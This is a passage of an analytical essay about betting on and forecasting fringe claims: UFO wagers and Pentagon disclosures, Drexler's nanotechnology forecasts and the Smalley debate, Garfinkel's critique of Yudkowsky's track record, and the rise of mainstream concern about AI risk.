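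The time limit is a serious handicap for a believer. In 2024 Charlie Steiner, who had taken the original bet, explained why to another believer who wanted a similar one. He asked them to imagine betting on proof of alien visitors every five years since the Roswell story of 1947, and losing fifteen times in a row. If the visitors are real, something has kept the proof from the public very effectively, and will probably continue to. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such runs, puts the chance of success after fifteen failures at 1 in 17, or about 6%. To break even at 150 to 1, a believer who accepts that figure must think alien visitors are at least 11% likely to be real. At 50 to 1, the minimum is about 33%. The other believer still made the bet, and in November 2024 sent Steiner $1,000 against his promise of $50,000.

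Believers also risked not being paid. RatsWrongAboutUAP had paid in advance and was relying on near-strangers to hand over large sums years later. If only half of them would pay, the break-even probability at 150 to 1 roughly doubles, to 1.3%. A sceptic who privately expects to avoid paying can accept the bet while giving the believer's claim a higher probability than the odds suggest, which is one reason bettors made their promises in public.

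Escrow, where a third party holds the money, protects against default but is expensive for the sceptic. A believer who proposed a three-year bet soon after Yudkowsky's was willing to lower the odds to 75 to 1 for anyone who used escrow. The sceptic would have had to lock up $75,000 for three years to earn $1,000. At 4% interest, that money would have earned about $9,400, so even someone certain of winning should have refused unless the escrow account paid interest.

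The size of the stakes is also a problem, because losing $150,000 could ruin a person whose life would hardly change if they won $1,000. One reader suggested that both sides stake $1,000 and let a random number generator decide whether the winner collects. A believer who won would almost always be paid, while a sceptic who won would be paid about once in 150 times. This keeps the odds the same but limits each side's loss to $1,000. Neither this nor escrow addresses the possibility that money would matter less once aliens had arrived, which is also a problem for bets on AI catastrophe.

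One member who declined to bet said that it is hard to word a bet without loopholes and that bettors may have to explain it to their families, so refusing to bet is poor evidence of secret doubt. Those who did bet were presumably among the most confident people on the site, so their odds are also poor evidence of what the average member believed. The bets tested whether anyone would risk money on a strong opinion, and at least nine people did. They did not require anyone to investigate a sighting.

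### The chance of changing one's mind

A reader worried that if a bettor could lose at any moment in the five years, a muddled White House statement might convince everyone for a day and cost the sceptics their money. RatsWrongAboutUAP was willing to allow a month for things to settle. Another commenter replied that a well-calibrated sceptic had little to fear from such false alarms, because anyone with a credence below 0.5% should think there is less than a 1% chance that it will ever rise above 50%.

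This follows from a basic property of Bayesian credences. Today's credence has to equal the average of the credences one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who expected to be more convinced next year, on average, ought to be more convinced already. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.5%, and let c be the chance that their credence goes above 50% at some point. Imagine recording it the first time that happens, or at the deadline if it never does. The cases that cross the line contribute at least c × 50% to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So:

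c × 50% ≤ 0.5%, and therefore c ≤ 1%

That is a comfortable margin at 50 to 1, where a bettor breaks even at a 2% chance of losing, but not at 150 to 1, where the break-even chance is 0.66%. If a brief spike counts as losing, only a credence below 0.33% guarantees that the 150 to 1 bet is worth taking. The argument also assumes that the sceptic responds to evidence correctly. A person who overreacts to headlines will cross 50% more often than the formula allows.

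### Hanson's polls and his research budget

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, thinks the usual credences are far too low. In *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending*, he reports polling X users on how likely it was that at least one apparently amazing UFO sighting in the last century was genuine and not the work of any human power. The median answer was about 1.3 in 100,000. His own estimate is above 1%, nearly a thousand times higher, which put him in the top fifth of respondents.

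He also asked how much the world should spend on studying UFOs if it knew for a fact that such a sighting had occurred. The median was about 1% of world income, or $1.2 trillion a year. Hanson then assumes that the right budget is proportional to the probability:

$1.2 trillion × 0.000013 ≈ $15 million a year

$1.2 trillion × 0.01 = $12 billion a year

Five language models estimated for him that the world now spends $20 million to $50 million. The poll's median therefore supports roughly the current level of spending, while Hanson's credence implies several hundred times as much.

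This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the budget should rise in proportion to the probability. That is right if each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of value. If value grows with the square root of spending instead, the best budget rises with the square of the probability, and a 1% chance justifies $120 million a year. Governments can also spend in stages. With a few good instruments, they could learn whether the next hundred million was worth spending long before they had spent $12 billion.

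Hanson supports his estimate with betting odds. He found bookmakers offering 20 to 1 and 100 to 1 on the discovery of alien life anywhere within a year, and a 150 to 1 bet on clear evidence within five years that UFOs are alien. He thought these odds fit a chance above 1% much better than a chance of 1 in 100,000. Two of his readers objected. One said that betting markets often work badly once a probability falls to around 1%, and the other thought bookmakers were limiting their possible losses while taking money from a few enthusiasts. Another problem with the 150 to 1 bet is that a sceptic would accept it whether they put the chance of aliens at 1 in 200 or one in a million.

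A more awkward point for the sceptics is that nobody knows how to estimate such a probability. One critic of these estimates suggested that an honest range might run from one in a quadrillion to one in two. Spending decisions depend on the average across the range, which is dominated by the high end. If credence is spread evenly over the powers of ten in that range, the average is about 1.5%, slightly above Hanson's minimum. Lowering the top of the range to one in a hundred reduces the average to 0.03%. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight to give the high end, which neither polls nor betting odds can settle.

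### Stones from the sky

People who take UFOs seriously often mention meteorites. In the eighteenth century, many scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. French chemists, including Antoine Lavoisier, examined one that had reportedly fallen at Lucé in 1768 and decided it was an ordinary stone struck by lightning. In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued that such stones came from space, but most of his colleagues did not believe him. In April 1803 thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate.

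Biot concluded that the stones had fallen. *The moral evidence for sprites*, a newsletter essay, explains that he relied on physical evidence, the stones themselves, and on "moral" evidence, the testimony of many witnesses who all described the same bombardment of their fields. The essay proposes giving testimony more weight when a phenomenon is brief, unpredictable and impossible to reproduce in a laboratory, since people are unlikely to lie about what they saw.

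The sociologist Ron Westrum studied the episode in 1978 as an example of how scientists deal with reports of events they cannot produce at will. The comparison with UFOs is fair in this respect. Falling stones and UFOs are both rare and brief, and scientists mostly hear about them from strangers. Ridicule can keep those strangers quiet, so experts receive fewer reports than there were events and take the shortage as a reason for doubt.

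But meteorites left stones that could be studied. In 1802, a year before the fall at L'Aigle, the English chemist Edward Howard found nickel in several that had fallen in different countries, which was hard to explain if they were local rocks. Anyone with a sample could repeat the analysis. UFO witnesses have rarely had comparable evidence to offer. The main worry about their testimony is honest error, since a pilot can describe a light truthfully and be wrong about what it was.

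If Grusch's sources were right, the government would have the equivalent of the stones, and the comparison would be much closer. *Dealing with UFO claims* relays a journalist's report that Grusch gave Congress the locations of the craft and the names of the people who control access to them. Someone with the right clearance could check that claim.

### What the Pentagon's investigators found

The US Defense Department set up the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) in 2022 to investigate UFO reports. In March 2024, the Pentagon announced that it had found no evidence of aliens (Tucker, 2024). AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion. AARO says there is no evidence that the government or any private organisation has ever captured or exploited material from a UFO.

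AARO received 319 reports in the reporting period that ended on 30 May 2025. It resolved 114 of them, along with 256 older cases, and attributed every one to something ordinary, mostly satellites, balloons, birds, aircraft or drones. A new modelling tool let analysts identify 238 sightings as sunlight reflecting off satellites. These included all 42 reports that civilian pilots made of objects in space, though pilots are presumably better than most people at identifying lights in the sky.

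Among the unresolved cases, AARO archived 191 of the 319 reports (60%) because they contained too little data to assess, and picked nine for further analysis by specialists. The Debrief's *AARO's latest UAP report finds no evidence of exotic technology* takes the unresolved cases to mean that some reports "continue to defy straightforward explanation". This may be true of the nine, but it misdescribes the archived reports. A badly filmed balloon and a badly filmed spacecraft would both be archived, so archiving a report is no evidence either way. AARO also mentions accounts of objects that seemed to outperform any known technology, but says that no technical data came with them.

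Captain Edward Ruppelt, who ran the Air Force's UFO investigation, said in 1952 that about 20% of roughly 800 cases remained unexplained after analysis. More than seventy years later, some sightings are still unexplained, even though sensors have improved enormously. Satellite images confirmed sailors' accounts of milky seas, but better instruments have produced no similar confirmation for UFOs and have shown that many UFO sightings were satellites.

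### The files released since May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the Pentagon began publishing declassified UFO files from across the government. ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) describes a first batch that included pilots' reports, FBI interviews and a transcript in which the Apollo 11 astronaut Buzz Aldrin mentions a bright light. Many sightings were near military operations, most likely because the Pentagon has its best sensors there.

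Over two days in 2023, federal law-enforcement officers in the western United States independently reported strange orbs, and one described orbs launching other orbs. The Pentagon called these reports "among the most compelling" it holds. *Department Of War Denies Existence Of Video*, an article in Public, a newsletter that accuses the government of a cover-up, found faults in AARO's memo on the case. The memo counts six witnesses, but the released file contains five, and it denies that any video exists, although one witness mentioned making one. The article also complains that the second volume of AARO's history of government UFO investigations is more than two years overdue. These faults are good reasons to want a more careful office, but they are weaker evidence of hidden spacecraft, because bureaucracies make mistakes and miss deadlines on every subject.

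Further batches followed every few weeks. *6th batch of Pentagon UAP files* (Anderson, 2026) found no "smoking gun" in the 72 files released on 18 September. By then, 447 files had been released in total, according to MeriTalk. Days earlier, the Pentagon had opened a protected channel for its current and former staff to share what they knew.

The seventh batch, on 23 October, included a report by two federal agents, both trained observers, that in June 2026 a silent, matte-black triangle rose above a ridge near a sensitive site in the western United States. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon UFO Files Detail FBI Agents' Report of Silent Black Triangle* compares the two official accounts. According to the agents' signed statement, they watched it for about three seconds. According to AARO's memo, it climbed for about ten seconds, hovered for twenty and then banked away into a canyon. One agent saw it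 through a handheld thermal device, but the release includes no radar track or video, and a search of the canyon the next morning found no wreckage.

Sean Kirkpatrick, AARO's former director, told Fox News that treating such testimony as settled because of who gave it was a form of authority bias. His comments appear in Vesti.bg's *Черният триъгълник, забелязан от агенти на ФБР*, a Bulgarian report on the interview. He said none of the observations his office had analysed fitted an extraterrestrial origin. He suggested advanced aircraft as one explanation for triangles, since people had reported the F-117 stealth plane before the public knew about it. Secret aircraft would also explain some of the official silence, because a military that has them will withhold its best footage whether or not aliens exist. The withholding therefore shouldn't change anyone's credence much.

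The eighth batch came out on 20 November (Anderson, 2026, *Pentagon UAP files part 8*). CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* reports that in 2009 a defence contractor designed an underground vault in Nevada for alien hardware and tissue it hoped to obtain. No public record shows that anyone built it. Another file concerns eight radar detections over 84 seconds in 2023. A single object would have had to travel at 1,650 miles an hour or more to cause them all, but the Pentagon says the data cannot establish that there was only one.

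Official attention to UFOs has grown a great deal since the bets began, but no proof of an exotic origin has emerged. A government worried about foreign drones has to take unidentified objects seriously, so the attention has an ordinary explanation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon investigating UFO UAP event near Virginia coast* (2026) describes a case that is still open, in which the Navy recorded roughly 100 objects off Virginia. AARO thinks the two surface vessels involved were probably uncrewed.

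The releases should count somewhat against alien visitors for someone who thought in 2023 that disclosure was close, because hundreds of files and a protected channel for insiders gave better evidence a fair chance to appear. They count for less if the government is still withholding the important material. But a believer who argues this is also predicting that the material will stay secret, and that would make a bet with a deadline harder to win. The black triangle can't help RatsWrongAboutUAP win the bet with Yudkowsky, because nobody reported it until nearly three years after the bet's cut-off date. To win Yudkowsky's $150,000, RatsWrongAboutUAP needs an exotic explanation for some older sighting by the summer of 2028.

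## Nanotechnology forecasts by Extropians and early rationalists

Yudkowsky, who in 2023 bet $150,000 against UFOs having an exotic explanation, made a confident fringe forecast as a young man. In the late 1990s, he expected machines that build things atom by atom to arrive by 2010, and thought they would probably lead to human extinction unless superintelligent AI came first. The machines have not arrived, and critics cite the forecast as a reason to distrust what he now says about AI.

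### Drexler's assemblers

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines, which he called molecular assemblers, that would hold a reactive molecule in the exact position needed against a growing structure, let the two bond, and repeat. According to Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), he thought they could build almost anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open up the solar system. In Drexler's later designs, the machines sit inside a desktop factory. The smallest devices join molecular parts, and conveyors carry the joined parts to larger devices, which assemble finished products.

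The machines would be fast because they are small. An arm a million times shorter has a millionth of the distance to travel, so at the same speed it completes a million times as many movements per second. A factory that needed twelve days to process its own weight in parts would need about one second if its machinery shrank by that factor.

Assemblers would also have to copy themselves. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Drexler expected a single device to perform about a million reactions a second. If each reaction added one atom, one device would take 1.6 billion years to make a gram. Making it in an hour would take about 14 trillion devices, and nobody could supply that many unless the machines copied themselves. A machine that copied itself every hour, as would each of its copies, could produce a trillion in under two days. Drexler therefore warned in the same book that self-copying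 assemblers could threaten all life on Earth.

### Who the Extropians were

Drexler's ideas were popular with the Extropians, a loose group of mostly libertarian technological optimists who argued on an internet mailing list in the 1990s. They were transhumanists, meaning they wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Tabarrok's *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023) lists Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members.

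Maxwell Tabarrok read the group's archived discussions and reviewed a set of 1995 forecasts in which Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. More than thirty years later, neither exists or looks close. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) cites Tabarrok's review as a case of speculation "going badly wrong", although he credits people from the same circles with foreseeing how much AI would matter.

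The group also had successes. Tabarrok was repeatedly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk its members had covered in 1996. Two members, Szabo and Wei Dai, had each designed a digital currency by the end of the 1990s. Both, along with fellow member Hal Finney, are leading candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin.

These successes are harder to score than the dated forecasts, because an active mailing list produces thousands of ideas and people later remember the ones that mattered. Raising an argument in 1996 that others take seriously thirty years later shows good judgement about which questions are important, but not an ability to predict when something will happen.

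### "No later than 2010"

Yudkowsky set out his nanotechnology forecast in an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, quotes it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky knew of a graph that projected control over single atoms around 2035, but he thought newer instruments had made it obsolete. He believed that Drexler was then predicting 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010".

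His two main reasons were that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into the corresponding protein, and that microscope probes could put single atoms where researchers wanted them. He wrote that 100 kilobytes of information from the future, specifying the right protein, would give us nanotechnology overnight. The gap in his argument was that biologists in 1999 did not know which protein to make. They could not even reliably predict the shape into which a given protein would fold. Computers could not do this well until around 2020.

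Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would lead to extinction through deliberate misuse, because he considered it virtually certain that someone would misuse a technology able to destroy the planet. He thought civilisation might go through several rounds of war and recovery, but would keep changing until it either created a superintelligence or wiped itself out. He therefore wanted superintelligence to come first. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build it. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason.

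### Could the machines work at all?

The best-known scientific critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. According to the subtitle of his 2001 *Scientific American* article, as listed in Drexler's reply, we will "never" see such robots.

Smalley made two objections. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so a machine would need many fingers to control them all. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley as writing that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers".

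Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay together without being held. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines.

Smalley then changed his argument. If the assembler worked like an enzyme, he wrote, it would need water, and enzymes in water cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If it worked without water, he added, Drexler needed to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that they would position molecules mechanically, bringing them together at the right angle and preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping them away from everything else they might react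 with.

In his final letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that a robot arm could force a reaction, but usually not the one its designer wanted. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

Drexler was right about the fingers, and Smalley's claim about water was too strong, because chemists at MIT had reported in 1984 that a pig digestive enzyme works in an almost dry organic solvent. In a letter included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he knew of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse the argument about water. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine of technology and society, went further and wrote that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against him.

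But the failure of his critics' arguments did not prove Drexler right. Smalley's last point was that nobody had shown which reactions would work, in what order and how reliably, and Drexler could answer only with calculations. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council, reviewing the idea at the request of Congress, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems might reach. That seems the fairest verdict on the exchange, and it did not support any forecast of when the technology would arrive.

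### Atomically precise manufacturing in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated an assembler that could build a useful product, let alone copy itself. Researchers can place individual atoms, but slowly and for special purposes. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described a quantum processor with 11 quantum bits, built around phosphorus atoms that its engineers had positioned in silicon with a scanning microscope, a method that makes one tiny device at a time.

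Protein design has advanced further. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and in 2025 his group reported enzymes it had designed from scratch. In 2003 Drexler named protein engineering and the manipulation of atoms with microscope probes as two of the routes to his goal. Both are active fields, but neither has yet produced a general-purpose factory.

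Other forecasters were also too early. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to combat poverty, overcome disease and extend lives. In the same debate, Drexler used Smalley's own words against him, quoting his remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. The first part of the remark describes the Extropians' forecasts well, but whether the second part applies to molecular assembly is still an open question, because decades without a working machine do not prove that one can't be built.

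### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel wrote his 2022 post after Yudkowsky had published an essay that treated death by misaligned AI as virtually certain. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He did not tell people to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky wasn't asking anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage, which he called "still extremely high".

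Garfinkel opened with Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast because it closely resembled his current forecast about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than others that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel also cited Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that his small team would build an AI surpassing humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and counted both forecasts as clear failures.

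Garfinkel called his other examples more disputable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that would improve itself and abruptly transform the economy, without needing much computing power. His scenario still included nanotechnology, but now the AI would invent it. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had offered weak reasons for such an extreme view and had treated his early arguments for AI risk as more rigorous than they were.

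### Age, selection and the later record

Garfinkel conceded that it might be unfair to judge a man in his forties by an essay he wrote at twenty. One commenter compared it to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few young people decide that a technology will kill everyone within about a decade, start an organisation in response and devote years to it.

Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, which helps his case somewhat. But Garfinkel remembers Yudkowsky's account of his early mistakes as mostly about overlooking how hard it would be to make an AI safe. Correcting that mistake made Yudkowsky more alarmed, so it doesn't show that he has stopped being alarmed too easily.

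The choice of examples is a bigger problem. Garfinkel himself called them cherry-picked and expected a full review to reflect better on Yudkowsky. He later added that he should have explained how he found them, and that he had not supported the post's conclusion about deference well enough. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that anyone who breaks new ground will make mistakes, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim.

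Ngo also thought that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but he wanted people to defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, because he thought the hard part was knowing which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that someone can have original ideas without being reliable at estimating how likely they are to be true. He said that the first person to take the Covid-19 lab leak theory seriously, for example, is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

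Both points are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Ngo's point is good advice about whose arguments to read. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, pointed out in the thread that someone dividing money between causes also needs a probability of doom from AI. Work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity matters in the long run only if AI doesn't end it anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI halves the value of that work. At 95%, roughly what Ngo guessed Yudkowsky believed, a twentieth is left, and at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand, a ten-thousandth is left.

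Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed to his record after 2003. One commenter argued that from about 2004 to 2014 he was the best person in the world to listen to on the dangers of AI, but later decided that Bostrom had been slightly better. Ngo noted that the effective altruism community, which tries to find the best ways to do good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That shift is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was right, because he did much of the persuading.

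### How much a miss should count

Suppose someone makes forecasts at 90% confidence and we want to know whether they are well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten come true, or overconfident, meaning that only half do. Misses favour overconfidence, but by how much depends on how we came across them:

| Misses | Chance if calibrated | Chance if overconfident | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, one miss | 10% | 50% | 5 |
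| Two forecasts, two misses | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| Twenty forecasts, at least two misses | 61% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |

A reader who starts at even odds and sees two misses in two forecasts should be 96% sure that the forecaster is overconfident. If a critic found those two misses by searching through twenty forecasts, and says nothing about the other eighteen, the reader should be only 62% sure. The calculation treats the forecasts as independent, but Yudkowsky's early forecasts about nanotechnology and AI both came from a general belief that technology was about to accelerate. It also assumes that he stated 90% confidence, but he called the 2010 date a guess. Garfinkel's two clear examples therefore make overconfidence more likely but don't come close to proving it.

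Grading old forecasts is difficult too. In *futurist predictions*, Dan Luu examined old predictions by well-known futurists, and *dan luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his verdict as "overall quite bad". Karnofsky (2022) took a kinder view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. One of Karnofsky's readers complained that the grading had marked as wrong the novelist Robert Heinlein's 1949 forecast that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later.

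*Futurism's Track Record* suggests, as an informal impression, that futurists have often been right about what would become feasible but too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social consequences. This would explain part of the disagreement. If so, Yudkowsky's failed forecast is a good reason to distrust confident dates for new technologies, but a weaker reason to reject the technologies themselves.

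He predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and that it would probably destroy us if it came before superintelligence. Because it did not arrive, the second prediction remains untested. Extinction forecasts are also hard to score because nobody would survive to record a correct one, so every such forecast whose date has passed is a miss, however good the reasoning behind it.

The nanotechnology episode can change how much weight other people should give Yudkowsky's alarm about AI. If he would probably have become alarmed whether or not AI was dangerous, then his alarm has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and someone who raised their probability of danger from 5% to 50% only because he was worried should go most of the way back to 5%. They have no reason to go below 5%, since a poor forecast about nanotechnology is not evidence that AI is safe.

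## AI as a fringe concern, and what has been borne out

By the summer of 2015, worry about AI had spread well beyond Yudkowsky's circle. That summer, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He knew the movement mainly for mosquito nets and cage-free eggs, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He "came away … worried", according to the title of his report for the news site Vox, the opening of which survives in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Eleven years later, Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong.

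Matthews made two complaints in the Vox article. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply from inside the movement, quotes him as writing that effective altruism had started with global poverty and was turning into a way of "funding computer science research". He also objected to an argument he kept hearing from attendees, which Matt Ball (2021) quotes at length in *My expected value is bigger than yours*. They told him that 10⁵² people might live in the future, so even an infinitesimal improvement in their chances of existing outweighed anything one could do about poverty. On this reasoning, cutting the risk from AI by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10³² lives. Matthews answered that people could use the same logic to defend almost anything.

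Karnofsky (2016), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled hearing a similar argument from supporters of Yudkowsky's institute and said he had also rejected it, in 2012. The retraction does not undermine this objection. Nobody needs to invoke 10⁵² future people to justify working on a technology that has, say, a one in ten chance of transforming the world within their lifetime. Matthews now thinks he badly underestimated that chance.

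### The rules of thumb that misled him

Matthews blames two rules of thumb. The first was that serious institutions would have reacted if the danger were real. He expected mainstream computer scientists to issue joint statements, as climate scientists do, and insurers and banks to prepare for a shock. None of them did. He has since concluded that these institutions are worse at prediction than he thought, or have less reason to try. Most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would go, and businesses were unprepared for Covid-19 as well.

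Institutions' silence about a danger is evidence against it only if they would probably have spoken up had it been real. Suppose that, ten years ahead, they ignore 90% of real upheavals and 99% of false alarms. Their silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who gave the danger a 10% chance should therefore lower that only to about 9%, whereas Matthews treated the silence as nearly decisive.

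Matthews's second rule was to distrust anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but he thought an AI that could outsmart a person required too many leaps of imagination. In 2015 nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case for worrying rested on abstract argument and extrapolation. He had some reason to distrust such arguments, since the Extropians' forecasts about nanotechnology had gone badly. He still thinks this kind of speculation is unreliable, but he regrets using the rule to dismiss a claim without examining it.

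He concedes less than the headline suggests. He does not say that he should have adopted the exact views of the people he met, who disagreed with each other then and still do. He remains extremely sceptical of forecasts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, and doesn't expect AI-run robot factories in the desert any time soon, but he would now listen to someone who argued for either.

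Two things also weaken his testimony a little. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long paid for work on AI risk. The attendees he names also went on to very successful careers, such as Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of its model Claude. After eleven years, a journalist is much less likely to remember the attendees who bet their careers on something else and were wrong.

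### How the worry gained standing

AI researchers in 2015 had their own reasons to be wary of bold forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than its designers could design a still better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He thought someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. Neither forecast came true. Governments and companies later lost patience with the field more than once, and many researchers learned to avoid talking about human-level machines.

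The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject back in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*, and several prominent people in AI responded with scorn. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse.

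Later that year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the field's main American association on when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni presented this in *MIT Technology Review* as proof that experts did not see a threat. But as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply, he had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Respondents who thought it was more than 25 years away could still have considered it a threat.

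Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, sat on the panel that Matthews watched in 2015. Many specialists ridiculed the worry, but a few of the most eminent took it seriously from early on, so it was never as isolated as Wegener's theory was in North America or as cold fusion is now.

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Matthews had once waited for this kind of joint statement. By the time it came, anyone with an internet connection could already see that AI had become important, so he would have learned very little from his first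 rule that he couldn't find out for himself.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

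*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signers of an open letter wanted the means to slow AI down if it ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI's advance, in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A person could sign such a letter while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. Still, the chief executive of a leading AI company was willing to sign his name to a worry that had earned people a Luddite Award in 2016.

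### Why a forecast counts for more than a signature

The growing acceptance of AI risk is some evidence that the worry is sound, but a successful forecast is usually better evidence. Opinions spread from person to person, so 1,324 signatures represent far fewer than 1,324 independent judgements. The signatories also chose where to work, and people who thought in 2015 that AI would be enormously important, like Olah, were more likely to join or found AI companies. The opinions of those companies' employees partly reflect that choice. Some signatories may also gain if the public thinks their products are powerful, though others would lose money if governments slowed the industry down.

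Acceptance can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. If a computer scientist became worried because of ChatGPT, someone who has already taken ChatGPT into account learns little from the scientist's worry. The 2026 letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident with its own systems, so the letter and the incident are hard to treat as separate evidence.

Suppose a statement warning of extinction from AI, like the one in 2023, had a 60% chance of attracting wide support if AI is dangerous and a 40% chance if it isn't, because impressive chatbots would alarm people either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who put the probability of danger at 5% should raise it to about 7%.

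In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave about 8%. In 2022, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave it 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

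Yudkowsky gave the outcome about seven times the probability that the superforecasters did (16 ÷ 2.3). Someone who had trusted the two views of AI progress equally should now favour his by seven to one, a credence of 87%. That is a much larger change than the signatures justify. Nobody could have produced the result by persuading others to believe in it, and the superforecasters could have given a higher number.

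One success is a small sample, and this one is as easy to cherry-pick as the nanotechnology miss. Yudkowsky also gave the result less than even odds. The forecast was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, so it supports his alarm only as far as that alarm depended on rapid progress.

The worry about AI combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that AI would become powerful quickly, that AI systems would act against their developers' intentions, and that this would lead to catastrophe.

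### Rapid progress

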